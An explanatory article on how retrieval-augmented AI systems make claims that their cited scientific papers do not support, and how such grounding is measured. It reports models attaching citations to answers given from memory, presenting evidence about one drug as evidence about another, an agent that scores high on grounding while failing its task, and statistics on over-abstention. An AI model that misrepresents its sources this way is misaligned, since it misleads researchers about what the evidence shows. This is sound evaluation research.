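# Unsupported Claims in AI Systems That Reason Over Scientific Papers: Measurement, Causes and the Cost of Longer Reasoning Chains

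## How AI systems draw conclusions from retrieved papers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes the answer from them. When the documents are research papers, the answer usually reads like a short literature review, with citations after many of its sentences. Scientists use such systems to survey a field, look up a finding, or search for connections between findings in different fields.

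The purpose of retrieving papers is to give readers citations they can look up, since a language model that answers from memory can invent references. However, a cited paper can exist and still not support the sentence that cites it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an overview of research with AI agents, notes that these errors can be harder to detect because the source is real.

### Four invented papers

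Suppose an ecologist asks such a system whether clearing forest harms coral reefs, and the search finds four papers. The papers and their findings are invented for this example. Each arrow in the table means "contributes to".

| Paper (invented) | Its key sentence | Links a reader might draw from it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | "On steep slopes in one tropical river basin, soil runoff rose after forest clearing." | forest clearing → soil runoff |
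| P2 | "In a computer simulation of one wet season, runoff raised the nutrient load of coastal water and made the water cloudy." | runoff → nutrient load; runoff → cloudy water |
| P3 | "In laboratory tanks, a higher nutrient load sped up algal growth." | nutrient load → algal growth |
| P4 | "In surveys of shallow inshore reefs, coral decline went along with algal growth and with cloudy water." | algal growth → coral decline; cloudy water → coral decline |

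Every sentence has a qualifier. P1 covers steep slopes in a single basin, P2 is a simulation, P3's results come from tanks, and the surveys in P4 show only correlation. An answer such as "deforestation kills coral by feeding algae" omits these qualifiers, but with four citations it would still look well sourced.

### From the question to the cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects papers and cuts them into passages, because a search over short passages can find the relevant part of a long paper. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, cut 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and attached the paper's title to each block, which gave 234 million passages. Cutting can separate a result from its qualifiers. P2 mentions the simulation in the same sentence as the result, but a real paper may mention it only in the methods section, several blocks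 away. Some systems keep even less text. *SciRet* (2026) describes one that uses only titles and abstracts, and its ethics statement includes a warning that important full-text context may be missing.

The search relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system computes an embedding for the question and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are nearest to it. OpenScholar retrieves the top 100 this way, and also uses a language model to turn the question into keywords for an academic search engine and runs a web search restricted to academic sites.

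The search yields hundreds of candidate passages, too many to pass on, so a second model ranks them. It reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance, whereas the search model processed the two separately. This is slower but more accurate. Asai and colleagues also factor citation counts into the ranking and keep at most three passages from any one paper.

A high relevance score is weak evidence that a passage supports a claim. A paper on forest clearing and river fish shares many words with the ecologist's question but has no information about coral. *DeepEra* (2026), which proposes a ranking method meant to filter out such passages, describes how text that is similar in meaning but logically irrelevant adds noise to the answer. Once such a passage is in the prompt, the model has no principled way to discount it, according to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*,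 and may use it as if it supported the claim.

To write the answer, the model takes the question and the remaining passages and produces text with citation markers. It can also draw on what it learned in training, so the text may go beyond the passages. In a small trial, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) found in *TRIAGE* that a capable model can answer from memory when the search has missed the needed evidence. The answer then looks correct, and the failed search goes unnoticed.

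Writing in a single pass can also produce unsupported claims. In OpenScholar, the model therefore generates up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if a comment points to missing material, and revises. Finally, it adds citations to statements that need them but lack them. A citation added at this stage may well support its sentence, but it isn't evidence of where the sentence came from.

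More recent systems search repeatedly. According to *Now in Nature* (2026), Ai2, which co-developed OpenScholar, is extending the approach with multi-step search in a system called DR Tulu. *Search depth* is the number of searches or tool calls a system makes before writing. It differs from the number of steps in the argument the system then writes, since a system can run thirty searches and still draw a one-step conclusion.

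### Claims and support

To judge an answer, a reader first has to split it into claims. A *claim* is the smallest statement in the answer that the reader can check separately. For example, "Clearing forest increases runoff, which feeds algae" contains at least two claims.

Isolating a claim often means restoring words missing from the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of an answer about penguins with a citation directly after the word "tallest". The statement is that one word, but the underlying claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

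*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) requires a sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was said. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader doesn't know who "he" is. Changing "He" to "George Harrison" still doesn't establish when he was 25, but the sentence passes once it adds "when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A similar scientific example would be "runoff rose", which a reader can't check without knowing where it rose and after what.

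Rashkin and colleagues count such a sentence *s*, interpreted at a time *t*, as attributable to the passages *P* that the system supplies with it if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". In the example of the invented papers, "according to P3, nutrients speed up algal growth in laboratory tanks" passes this test, but "according to P3, nutrients speed up algal growth on reefs" fails, although the two differ by a few words and a biologist might believe both.

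The definition lets evaluators choose the level of confidence, so two careful evaluators can score the same answer differently without either making a mistake. *P* may also contain several passages, and supporting a claim may take some reasoning across them. For example, Harrison's birth date and the album's release date together support the claim about his age, even if no source states the age.

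A *supported* (or *grounded*) claim is one that follows from the retrieved text. A *grounding failure* is a claim, or a chain of claims, that a system presents as supported by retrieved papers when it is not. If the system presents the link between nutrients and reef algae as its own conjecture, the link is not a grounding failure, because the system has not claimed that P3 supports it.

### Supported claims can be false

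Rashkin and colleagues test whether a source supports a claim. They deliberately leave out whether the source is true, and they assign its quality to separate measures. If a model recalls a correct fact from training but cites a paper that does not contain it, the true claim is still a grounding failure. A model can also faithfully repeat a paper that is wrong, in which case the claim is supported but false.

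A retrieved paper can itself be wrong, as an example from literature-based discovery shows. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a connection between two groups of medical articles that did not cite each other. One group showed that fish oil can lower the viscosity of blood, and the other reported abnormally high viscosity in patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, suggesting that fish oil might help them. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) and *EpiphaNet* (Cohen, Whitfield and colleagues, 2010) both give this account. But *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) reverses both findings, associating the disease with reduced viscosity and fish oil with high viscosity. A system that retrieved only this survey and copied the sentence would repeat the error and still score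 perfectly on support.

Retracted papers, which a journal has formally withdrawn, create the same problem on a larger scale. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) estimates that about 12,200 of them are in peS2o v2, the collection of papers that OpenScholar searched in its published evaluations. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so a system that relies only on this collection could not warn its users about those papers. Some retracted papers may still have sound findings, because papers are also retracted for reasons other than error. Among the retracted papers Gracia found in the collection, the retraction notice cites errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%.

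Without a retraction notice, models often fail to recognize that an article has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models labeled the article as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases.

Tools with search have also done badly. Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles. When asked for an overview of the topic, Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases, the fewest of any tool, and SciSpace, a tool made for research, did so in 8, the most. The sample is small and the tools were mid-2025 versions, so their ranking means little now. A more lasting concern is that, as Hammer suggests,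 the research tools did poorly because several rely on databases that their operators do not regularly update from sources that record retractions.

This looks more like missing information than poor reasoning. Gracia also showed five models the original and corrected wording of passages of EU law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version about half the time. With a date on each version and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time. The test was easy, as he points out, and concerned law rather than science, but it suggests that a system should fetch a paper's status along with its text.

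*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well an answer avoids relying on retracted papers. It divides the number of retracted papers that the answer uses as support without a warning by the number of citations that support claims, then subtracts the result from one. Discussing a retraction as history does not lower the score. This score should be reported alongside a measure of support, because neither can replace the other.

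### Conclusions that no single paper states

Swanson's discovery also shows why scientific synthesis is a hard case, since a reader cannot look up the interesting conclusion in any existing publication. He described knowledge that "can be public, yet undiscovered" (quoted in *LLM4SR*, 2025). In his example, one literature linked fish oil to blood viscosity and another linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's disease, but no publication linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease.

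Swanson and Smalheiser write that the purpose of such a join is to draw attention to an association between A and C that may be worth investigating, not to "prove" it. In the fish oil case, the first clinical trial to show a benefit came two years after Swanson's analysis. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, likewise writes of Swanson's later work on magnesium and migraine that independent experiments still have to test a hypothesis after the literature has suggested it.

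The invented papers form the same kind of chain, with more links, and none of them mentions both forest clearing and coral. Even if an evaluator confirms each link against its paper, qualifier included, the chain can still fail because the conditions in one paper have to match those in the next. The runoff from P1's steep slopes would have to resemble the runoff in P2's simulation, and the nutrient load that P2 predicts would have to reach the levels in P3's tanks. No paper addresses either question. Harrison's age follows from two dates by arithmetic, but no comparable step leads from P1 to P4 to the conclusion that "clearing forest causes coral decline." The papers support only the weaker claim that clearing forest might contribute to coral decline by this route, which none of the four tested as a whole.

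### Making the links explicit

An ordinary RAG system links information from the retrieved papers as it writes, so nobody can see beforehand which links it will use. A graph-based system is meant to determine the links before the writing starts. After retrieval, a model extracts concepts and the relations between them from the papers to form a *concept graph*, a network whose nodes are the concepts and whose directed edges are the relations.

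The system then has to merge different names for the same concept. In the example, P1 yields "soil runoff" and P2 yields "runoff", and unless the software treats them as one node, there is no path from the forest to the reef. Some systems, including the one in *SciNets* (Dubey, 2026), make a second pass to add relations between concepts already in the graph and then remove malformed or isolated nodes.

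Next, the system selects a *path*, a sequence of connected edges, each of which is one *hop*. In symbols, a path v₀ → v₁ → … → v_L has L hops and L + 1 nodes, and L is its *path depth*. The example offers two paths from forest clearing to coral decline:

- forest clearing → soil runoff → nutrient load → algal growth → coral decline (four hops, from all four papers)
- forest clearing → soil runoff → cloudy water → coral decline (three hops, from P1, P2 and P4)

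*Graph-constrained reasoning* means that the model may use only paths that exist in the graph. Many graph-based systems are less strict. Of three well-known ones that TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues compare, only PathRAG retrieves paths. GraphRAG gives the model summaries of whole clusters of concepts, and LightRAG gives it the immediate neighbors of the concepts in the question.

In the last step, the model turns the selected path into prose. The *written chain* is the sequence of causes and effects that a reader can recover from it, and it may differ from the path. Given the four-hop path, a model might write, "Clearing forest loads coastal water with nutrients, and coral declines as a result." This written chain has two hops, forest clearing → nutrient load → coral decline, and neither hop is an edge in the graph.

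The opposite case, in which a sentence matches the graph but not the papers, is easier to miss. "Clearing forest increases runoff, runoff raises the nutrient load, nutrients feed algae, and algae kill coral" follows the path hop by hop, but it drops every qualifier, and its last clause makes a causal claim from P4's surveys. The definition by Rashkin and colleagues allows the source to be a graph as well as a text. The sentence would pass if checked against the graph, which has an edge from algal growth to coral decline, but it fails when checked against the papers. An evaluator who wants to know whether the literature supports a conclusion has to check it against the papers' own sentences.

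## Deciding whether a paper supports a claim, and scoring it

An evaluator who compares an answer with the sentences in the papers will find several kinds of error. These errors have different causes, so a single count gives a builder little idea of what to fix. The table shows an example of each kind, from possible answers to the ecologist's question about forest clearing and coral.

| Kind of error | Example | Problem |
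|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | "Coral decline has reduced local fish catches [P9]." | There is no such paper. |
| Real paper that does not contain the claim | "Runoff makes coastal water cloudy [P3]." | P3 covers nutrients and algae, not runoff. |
| Lost qualifier or widened scope | "A higher nutrient load speeds up algal growth on reefs [P3]." | P3's results come from laboratory tanks. |
| Evidence about one thing applied to another | "In laboratory tanks, a higher nutrient load sped up seagrass growth [P3]." | P3 measured algae. |
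| True statement without a citation | "Corals are animals." | The reader has nothing to look up. |
| Citation added after the model answered from memory | "In laboratory tanks, a higher nutrient load sped up algal growth [P3]." | The sentence matches P3, but the model did not get it from P3. |

Software can catch an invented reference by looking it up, and a model is less likely to invent one when it has to choose its citations from a short list. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, found no invented references when they gave a model five documents per question. A claim that omits a qualifier from the paper is harder to catch, since nearly every word of the claim also appears in the paper.

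The uncited sentence about corals is a milder problem. The system has not claimed that a paper supports it, so it isn't a grounding failure as defined above, and an auditor should count it separately. The error in the last row can't be detected from the text, because the answer looks the same whether the model read the fact in P3 or remembered it.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the claim. A correct citation is also *faithful* if the model retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the claim. If a model already knows the capital of Germany and then finds a document that agrees, its citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this *post-rationalization*.

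The text of an answer doesn't show whether a cited document influenced it, so the researchers tested indirectly. If a model cites by matching words, it should also cite an irrelevant document that contains those words. Command-R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations, answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, and added it to the end of another passage, such as one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model answered again with the altered passage among its documents. The researchers counted only the cases in which the same phrase appeared in the new answer.

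When the altered passage was random, the model cited it in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% (273 of 476) for passages the model had earlier judged relevant but not cited, and 55% (290 of 525) for passages it had cited for another statement.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited in the worst of three conditions. It doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Some of the planted phrases may also have worked as hints. When the model received only the altered passage, it still produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, though the researchers had expected almost none. The experiment is good evidence that this model often cites by matching words, but it can't establish the rate.

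In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the mechanism behind citation in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each prompt twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how much each copy changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the activation at the word "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. That activation apparently records whether the same name occurred in the document. The activation at the answer mattered less than they had expected. The questions asked for single facts and the model dates from 2024, so the details may not hold for current systems.

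A reader who wants to know whether the literature supports a claim needs only a correct citation, however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more to the person building the system, because a model that cites by matching names will sometimes cite a paper that contains the right name but doesn't support the claim.

### Real evidence about the wrong drug

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026), a preprint from the medical AI company Lunit, studies the opposite mismatch, where everything fits except the name. Someone asks about drug X, the search returns clinical evidence about drug Y, and the answer presents it as evidence about X. Every figure comes from a real document, so the answer can pass the usual checks for faithfulness, fabrication and citation.

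The authors tested 13 models on a benchmark they built to vary conditions one at a time. Under the most adversarial conditions, the models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases. Medical and biomedical models reached 86.7%, and the authors conclude that specialization makes the problem worse. When they removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the error disappeared, but the models made up evidence instead. Builders therefore can't fix the problem just by filtering out that evidence.

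Adversarial tests provide little information about ordinary use, so the study also measured a deployed system on 740 pairs of drugs and diseases. The system made the error in 7.8% of cases overall and in 13.6% of cases involving recently approved drugs. The study then added a check on whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. Measured against human labels, this check caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of the cases it flagged were errors.

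Caruzzo and colleagues write that no existing framework includes such a check. In principle, though, an ordinary claim-level check should catch the error if the evaluator first restores the missing subject, as Rashkin and colleagues require. A passage reporting a 40% response rate to drug Y agrees with "the response rate was 40%" but not with "the response rate to drug X was 40%". The check misses the error when the evaluator's list of claims leaves out the subject, or when the judge gives too little weight to names.

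Models make similar substitutions from memory. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines 70 answers in which models treated fictitious drugs as real. In 78.56% of them, annotators could trace at least part of the content to a real drug, often because the model had taken the fictitious name for an alias or brand name. Such mistakes seem likely in any field where many names are alike, such as those of genes or species.

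### From an answer to a score

In claim-level scoring, the evaluator usually splits the answer into claims, fetches the evidence for each, judges whether the evidence entails the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score. Evidence *entails* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the evidence is true.

**Splitting.** *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), a checking system for biomedical answers, uses a model to break each answer into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Ibuprofen", "may cause", "GI bleeding". Triples are easy to compare with a knowledge graph, but they have no obvious place for a qualifier. The triple "Nutrient load", "speeds up", "algal growth" would probably pass a check against P3 even if the original sentence had said "on reefs". Claims taken from scientific answers therefore need to keep their conditions.

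**Fetching.** The evaluator has to decide which text counts as evidence. Ji and colleagues use all the passages the system retrieved, but a citation score should use only the passages cited for the claim being scored. Some evaluators also search for new evidence. Sahoo et al. (2025) warn that embedding-based searches tend to rank passages that agree with a claim too high and miss passages that refute it. In their example, one study reports that a biomarker correlates with a disease, another finds "no association after adjustment for confounders", and a standard search favors the first. An evaluator who wants to find contradictions needs to search for them separately.

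A person can decide whether a source supports a claim, but a *judge model*, a language model given the same task, is much cheaper. MedRAGChecker uses three verdicts: entailed, contradicted, and neutral (the evidence does not settle the claim). Other evaluators add a "partial" verdict.

**Aggregating.** Suppose an answer has n claims. Let sᵢ be 1 if claim i follows from the retrieved text and 0 otherwise. Let rᵢ be 1 if the citations attached to claim i fully support it and 0 otherwise, so that a claim without citations gets 0. Finally, let mᵢ be the number of citations on claim i, and kᵢ the number of those that support it. Then:

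- support rate = Σsᵢ / n
- citation recall = Σrᵢ / n
- citation precision = Σkᵢ / Σmᵢ

The table applies these formulas to a ten-claim answer about the reef.

| | Claim | Citations | Follows from P1–P4 | Fully supported by its citations | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In one tropical river basin, soil runoff on steep slopes rose after forest clearing. | P1 | yes | yes | 1 of 1 |
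| 2 | In a simulation of one wet season, runoff raised the nutrient load of coastal water. | P2 | yes | yes | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | In the same simulation, runoff made the water cloudy. | P2, P4 | yes | yes | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | A higher nutrient load speeds up algal growth on reefs. | P3 | no | no | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | In laboratory tanks, a higher nutrient load sped up seagrass growth. | P3 | no | no | 0 of 1 |
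| 6 | In surveys of shallow inshore reefs, coral decline went along with algal growth. | none | yes | no | none |
| 7 | Corals are animals. | none | no | no | none |
| 8 | A higher nutrient load might contribute to coral decline by feeding algae. | P3, P4 | yes | yes | 2 of 2 |
| 9 | Forest clearing causes coral decline. | P1, P4 | no | no | 0 of 2 |
| 10 | Coral decline has reduced local fish catches. | P9 | no | no | 0 of 1 |

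Claims 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 follow from the retrieved papers, so the support rate is 5/10, or 50%. Claim 6 has no citation, so citation recall is 4/10, or 40%. Five of the 11 citations support their claims, which gives a citation precision of 45%.

Claim 7 is true but counts as unsupported because none of the four papers contains it. The verdict on claim 4 depends on the scale. If the scale includes "partial", a judge might well choose it, and if the evaluator then counts partial support as support, the support rate rises to 60% and citation recall to 50%. The three numbers measure whether citations are correct, not whether they are faithful, so they would be the same if the model had written claim 2 from memory and attached P2 afterward.

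### Claims that need two papers

Claim 8 needs both of its citations. P3 contains nothing about coral and P4 contains nothing about nutrients, so an evaluator who judges each citation separately would reject both. Citation recall would fall to 30% and citation precision to 27%, and the system would lose points for the kind of synthesis users want.

To measure recall, the evaluator should therefore give the judge all of a claim's cited passages at once. To measure precision, the evaluator can remove citations one at a time. A citation counts as supporting if its paper supports the claim by itself, or if the cited papers together support the claim only when that paper is included. Both citations on claim 8 count, but P4 does not count on claim 3 because P2 supports that claim without it.

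Joint judging can also fail, because a judge may find every part of a claim in the passages and miss that the parts don't fit together. Suppose the answer had also stated that P2's simulated nutrient load was high enough to speed up algal growth as in P3's tanks. Each paper reports its half of this, but neither compares the two loads. *When Verification Fails* (2026), a study of how such claims are wrongly accepted, builds test claims that keep all the facts of a sound claim and change only how they combine, so that no single sentence in the source refutes them. Evaluators could add a few such claims to any set they use to test a judge. It also helps to write out the assumption that joins two papers as a separate claim, which then needs its own support.

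Two papers may also be less independent than they look. If the P4 team had published a second article on the same surveys, citing both would add little support. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that judge models give too much credit to several papers from one medical trial. Its title indicates that recognizing the common origin does not prevent this. An evaluator can group papers by study before judging, so that the same data do not count twice.

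### A truncated passage and a false winner

Even with sound formulas, a small mistake in the judge's input can reverse a result. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared two systems on 13 questions about 24 papers. One was an ordinary RAG system that searched once. The other was an agent that browsed a wiki, a set of linked pages that a model had written from the papers in advance. Cochran preregistered the study, publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis beforehand, but added a claim-level analysis later. For that analysis, a model split the answers into 466 claims, 373 of which had citations. GPT-5.4 then labeled each cited claim as supported, partial, contradicted or unsupported, based on its cited passages.

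The first results strongly favored the wiki. However, the scoring script had cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters before GPT-5.4 saw it. The RAG system cited passages of about 2,500 characters and the wiki cited excerpts of about 430. The cut therefore shortened the evidence for 128 of the RAG system's 132 cited claims but left the evidence for all 241 of the wiki's intact. Cochran rescored the same claims on full passages, with the same prompt and model:

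| Share of cited claims | RAG, first reported | RAG, corrected | Wiki, first reported | Wiki, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 18.9% | 53.8% | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Unsupported | 34.1% | 12.1% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

The correction turned the wiki's 21-percentage-point lead on supported claims into a 12-point deficit. The wiki kept a smaller advantage on unsupported claims. To rule out chance variation between runs, Cochran also repeated the RAG scoring with the passages still cut. This changed only 19 of the 132 verdicts and left the supported rate at 22.7%, while scoring with full passages changed 57.

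The first version of the paper explained the wiki's lead by saying that compiling papers into a wiki puts the evidence into claim-shaped pieces. Cochran withdrew this explanation, which must have seemed reasonable before anyone found the error. Rerunning the script would not have exposed the error, because the script made the same cut each time. The error came to light only when people labeled a sample of the claims.

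Even after the script was corrected, the two systems were not fully comparable, because the RAG system cites passages from the papers and the wiki cites its own pages, which a model wrote. A wiki claim can match its page even if the page misstates the paper. A concept graph has the same problem, as the coral example showed. In both cases, the remedy is to check claims against the papers.

### How far to trust the judge

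For the human check, two annotators labeled 100 of Cochran's cited claims, 50 from each system, and agreed on whether the claim was supported in 94 cases. Cochran had decided in advance that the judge model would pass if it agreed with the annotators on at least 70% of claims and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement corrected for chance. It equals (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

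| | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with truncated passages | 54 of 100 (kappa 0.23) | 50 of 100 (kappa 0.19) |
| Judge with full passages | 69 of 100 (kappa 0.40) | 65 of 100 (kappa 0.33) |

Even with full passages, the judge fell just short of the standard when compared with each annotator. Cochran never had the annotators resolve their disagreements, and the judge might have reached 70% if it had been compared with labels they both agreed on.

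In every remaining error, the annotators considered the claim supported and the judge labeled it partial or, occasionally, contradicted. The annotators counted 78 and 82 of the 100 claims as supported, so by subtraction the judge counted only 47. If a judge correctly identifies a share a of the supported claims and a share b of the unsupported ones, a true support rate p will appear as pa + (1 − p)(1 − b). With the first annotator's labels as the truth, p is 0.78, a is about 0.60 and b is 1, which gives the observed 0.47. A judge this strict understates any system's support rate, but it can still rank two systems correctly if it is equally strict with both.

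The annotators judged 78% of the RAG system's cited claims to be supported, and 78% or 86% of the wiki's, depending on the annotator. With 50 claims per system, the check was too small to establish a difference between the systems. Evaluators planning a similar check can expect similar imprecision. Even with 100 independent claims, 70% agreement has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way, and claims from the same answer are not independent.

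Some judge errors come from misreading, even when no text is missing. In the first run, GPT-5.4 flagged an answer's hazard ratio of 1.38 (a comparison of risk between two groups) as contradicting a table that gave 1.37. The table contained both numbers, for two definitions of the outcome, and the answer had reported both correctly.

A second judge model can't replace human raters. In the preregistered part of the study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated whole answers from 1 to 10. Their ratings of how well the claims traced back to their sources had a rank correlation of only 0.04. The correlation was 0.81 for whether an answer connected findings from two or more papers, the one criterion with a countable definition. The study had only four criteria, so it can't show that concreteness caused the agreement, but the difference is a reason to ask judges narrow questions about single claims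 instead of asking for an overall grounding grade.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on particular verdicts. The combined judge in MedRAGChecker agreed with GPT-4.1, the model that supplied its training labels, on 87.4% of verdicts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 95.0 for neutral claims but 52.8 for entailed claims and 41.3 for contradicted ones. Contradicted claims are probably the most dangerous of the three in medicine.

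Ji and colleagues supplement the text-based judge with a biomedical knowledge graph. In their example, the retrieved text seems to support the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, because it never mentions Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious complication. The text-based judge assigns the claim a 0.93 probability of entailment. The graph assigns it a plausibility of 0.05, which lowers the combined score to 0.18.

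The graph can also introduce errors. Of the two graphs tested, DRKG covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims and BioPortal covered 94.2%. For answers from one model, Meditron3-8B, adding DRKG raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%. The authors attribute this increase to false contradictions on claims the graph did not cover. BioPortal lowered the share to 13.5% when they consulted it only where the text-based judge was confident of entailment (above 0.7) and the graph score was low (below 0.3).

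*Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, found similar gaps when matching drug names against a concept index for 13,746 abstracts. The search returned two abstracts for the cancer drug trastuzumab and none for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab. A missing link in a graph is therefore weak evidence against a claim.

Ji and colleagues report that, on claims whose verdict changed, agreement with human labels rose from 63.4% with text alone to 69.8% with the graph. This gain is hard to interpret because, if the two methods give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on the same claims and the human labels are also yes-or-no, exactly one method matches the label on each claim and the two figures should add up to 100%. They add up to 133%, so they must come from some other comparison. A combined score also uses knowledge from outside the retrieved text, so it mixes whether a claim is true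 with whether the sources support it. Evaluators who need both should report them separately.

### What to divide by

Two evaluators can agree on every verdict and still publish different scores if they divide by different totals. Cochran's corrected RAG score of 53.8% covers only cited claims. Counting uncited claims as unsupported lowers it to 47.3% and lowers the wiki's score from 41.5% to 31.6%. The wiki's score drops more because 76% of its claims had citations, compared with 88% for the RAG system.

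The wiki's answers were also about twice as long. The judge accepted 31.6% of the wiki's 316 claims and 47.3% of the RAG system's 150, or about 100 and 71 claims respectively. The wiki therefore gave readers more supported claims, but also many more that the judge did not accept. Which system is better depends on how much a reader minds sorting through the rejected claims.

Metric names can hide such choices. MedRAGChecker defines *faithfulness* as the share of claims that the evidence entails, which differs from what Wallat and colleagues mean by faithful citation. Its *hallucination rate* is the share that the evidence contradicts. A claim that the evidence never mentions is neutral and raises neither number. In the ten-claim answer, the claim about fish catches with its invented reference would not raise the hallucination rate.

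A system can also score well on any per-claim rate by making few claims. If the reef answer had stopped after claim 2, it would have scored 100% on support rate, citation recall and citation precision, but the ecologist would have learned nothing about coral from it.

A high support score can go with poor answers in practice, too. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to analyze data tables and record how each claim derives from the data. Its *grounding rate* is the share of an answer's claims that a judge can recover from the evidence the system exposes. The full system had a grounding rate of 87.61% and an overall task score of 73.68. A version that skipped training on complete worked examples had a grounding rate of 95.01% but a task score of only 37.78. According to Jin and colleagues, this version had learned to record evidence in the right format but not how to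 combine the steps needed to solve a task. The study covers tables, not papers, but the metric is calculated the same way for both.

A support rate should therefore appear next to a measure of what the answer covers, such as the number of supported claims or the share of expected points it includes. The evaluation also needs a score for *abstention*, which means declining to state a conclusion because the evidence is too thin. A system that always abstains makes no unsupported claims, but its support rate is undefined because there are no claims to divide by.

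Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested abstention in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* by giving 39 open models each question twice, once with a text that contained the answer and once with a nearly identical text that lacked the key information. *Over-answering* is the share of insufficient texts for which the model answers anyway, and *over-abstention* is the share of sufficient texts for which it declines. Most models leaned toward answering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over-answered 48.7% of the time and over-abstained 8.7% of the time. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct did nearly the reverse, over-answering 12.2% of the time and over-abstaining 48.4% of the time. Olmo would therefore rank far ahead of Llama on a test with only insufficient texts, but far behind on one with only sufficient texts.

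The pairs also reveal when a model answers from memory. If it answers correctly when the text lacks the necessary information, it probably knew the answer already. An ordinary accuracy test would count this as correct, but Zhang and colleagues count it as an error because the model was supposed to rely on the text. The best model in their comparison, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering, chose correctly between answering and abstaining on both versions of about 75% of the questions, and also gave the correct answer in about 64%. Larger models may do better than these mostly small ones, but size alone did not help within the same family. With reasoning switched on, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 over-answered 53.5% of the time, and the 9-billion-parameter version 17.3%.

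## How often claims part from the papers, and at which step

Published error rates for systems that work with scientific papers vary widely. In a cardiology test, no tool invented a reference when asked for up to ten, whereas on a set of biomedical questions, well over half of the citations failed to support their sentences. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted and which models it ran. Most of those models are at least a generation old, so the rates are a better guide to where problems occur than to how large they are now.

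### Citation accuracy on scientific questions

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Answering a question usually requires several papers. They scored citations with *citation F1*, which is 2PR/(P + R) for citation precision P and citation recall R. It is high only when both are high. The table shows scores out of 100 from their 2024 preprint. PaperQA2, another literature-review system, also ran on GPT-4o.

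| System | Computer science | Mixed fields | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages, one draft | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
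| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

Without search, GPT-4o scored close to zero mainly because most of the papers it cited did not exist (79% in computer science and 95% in biomedicine). This result is the source of the widely repeated figure of 78–90%, which appears in Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release for the version of the study published in *Nature* in February 2026. That figure describes a 2024 model citing from memory, so it isn't an error rate for RAG. OpenScholar's 8B model invented no papers in the same test.

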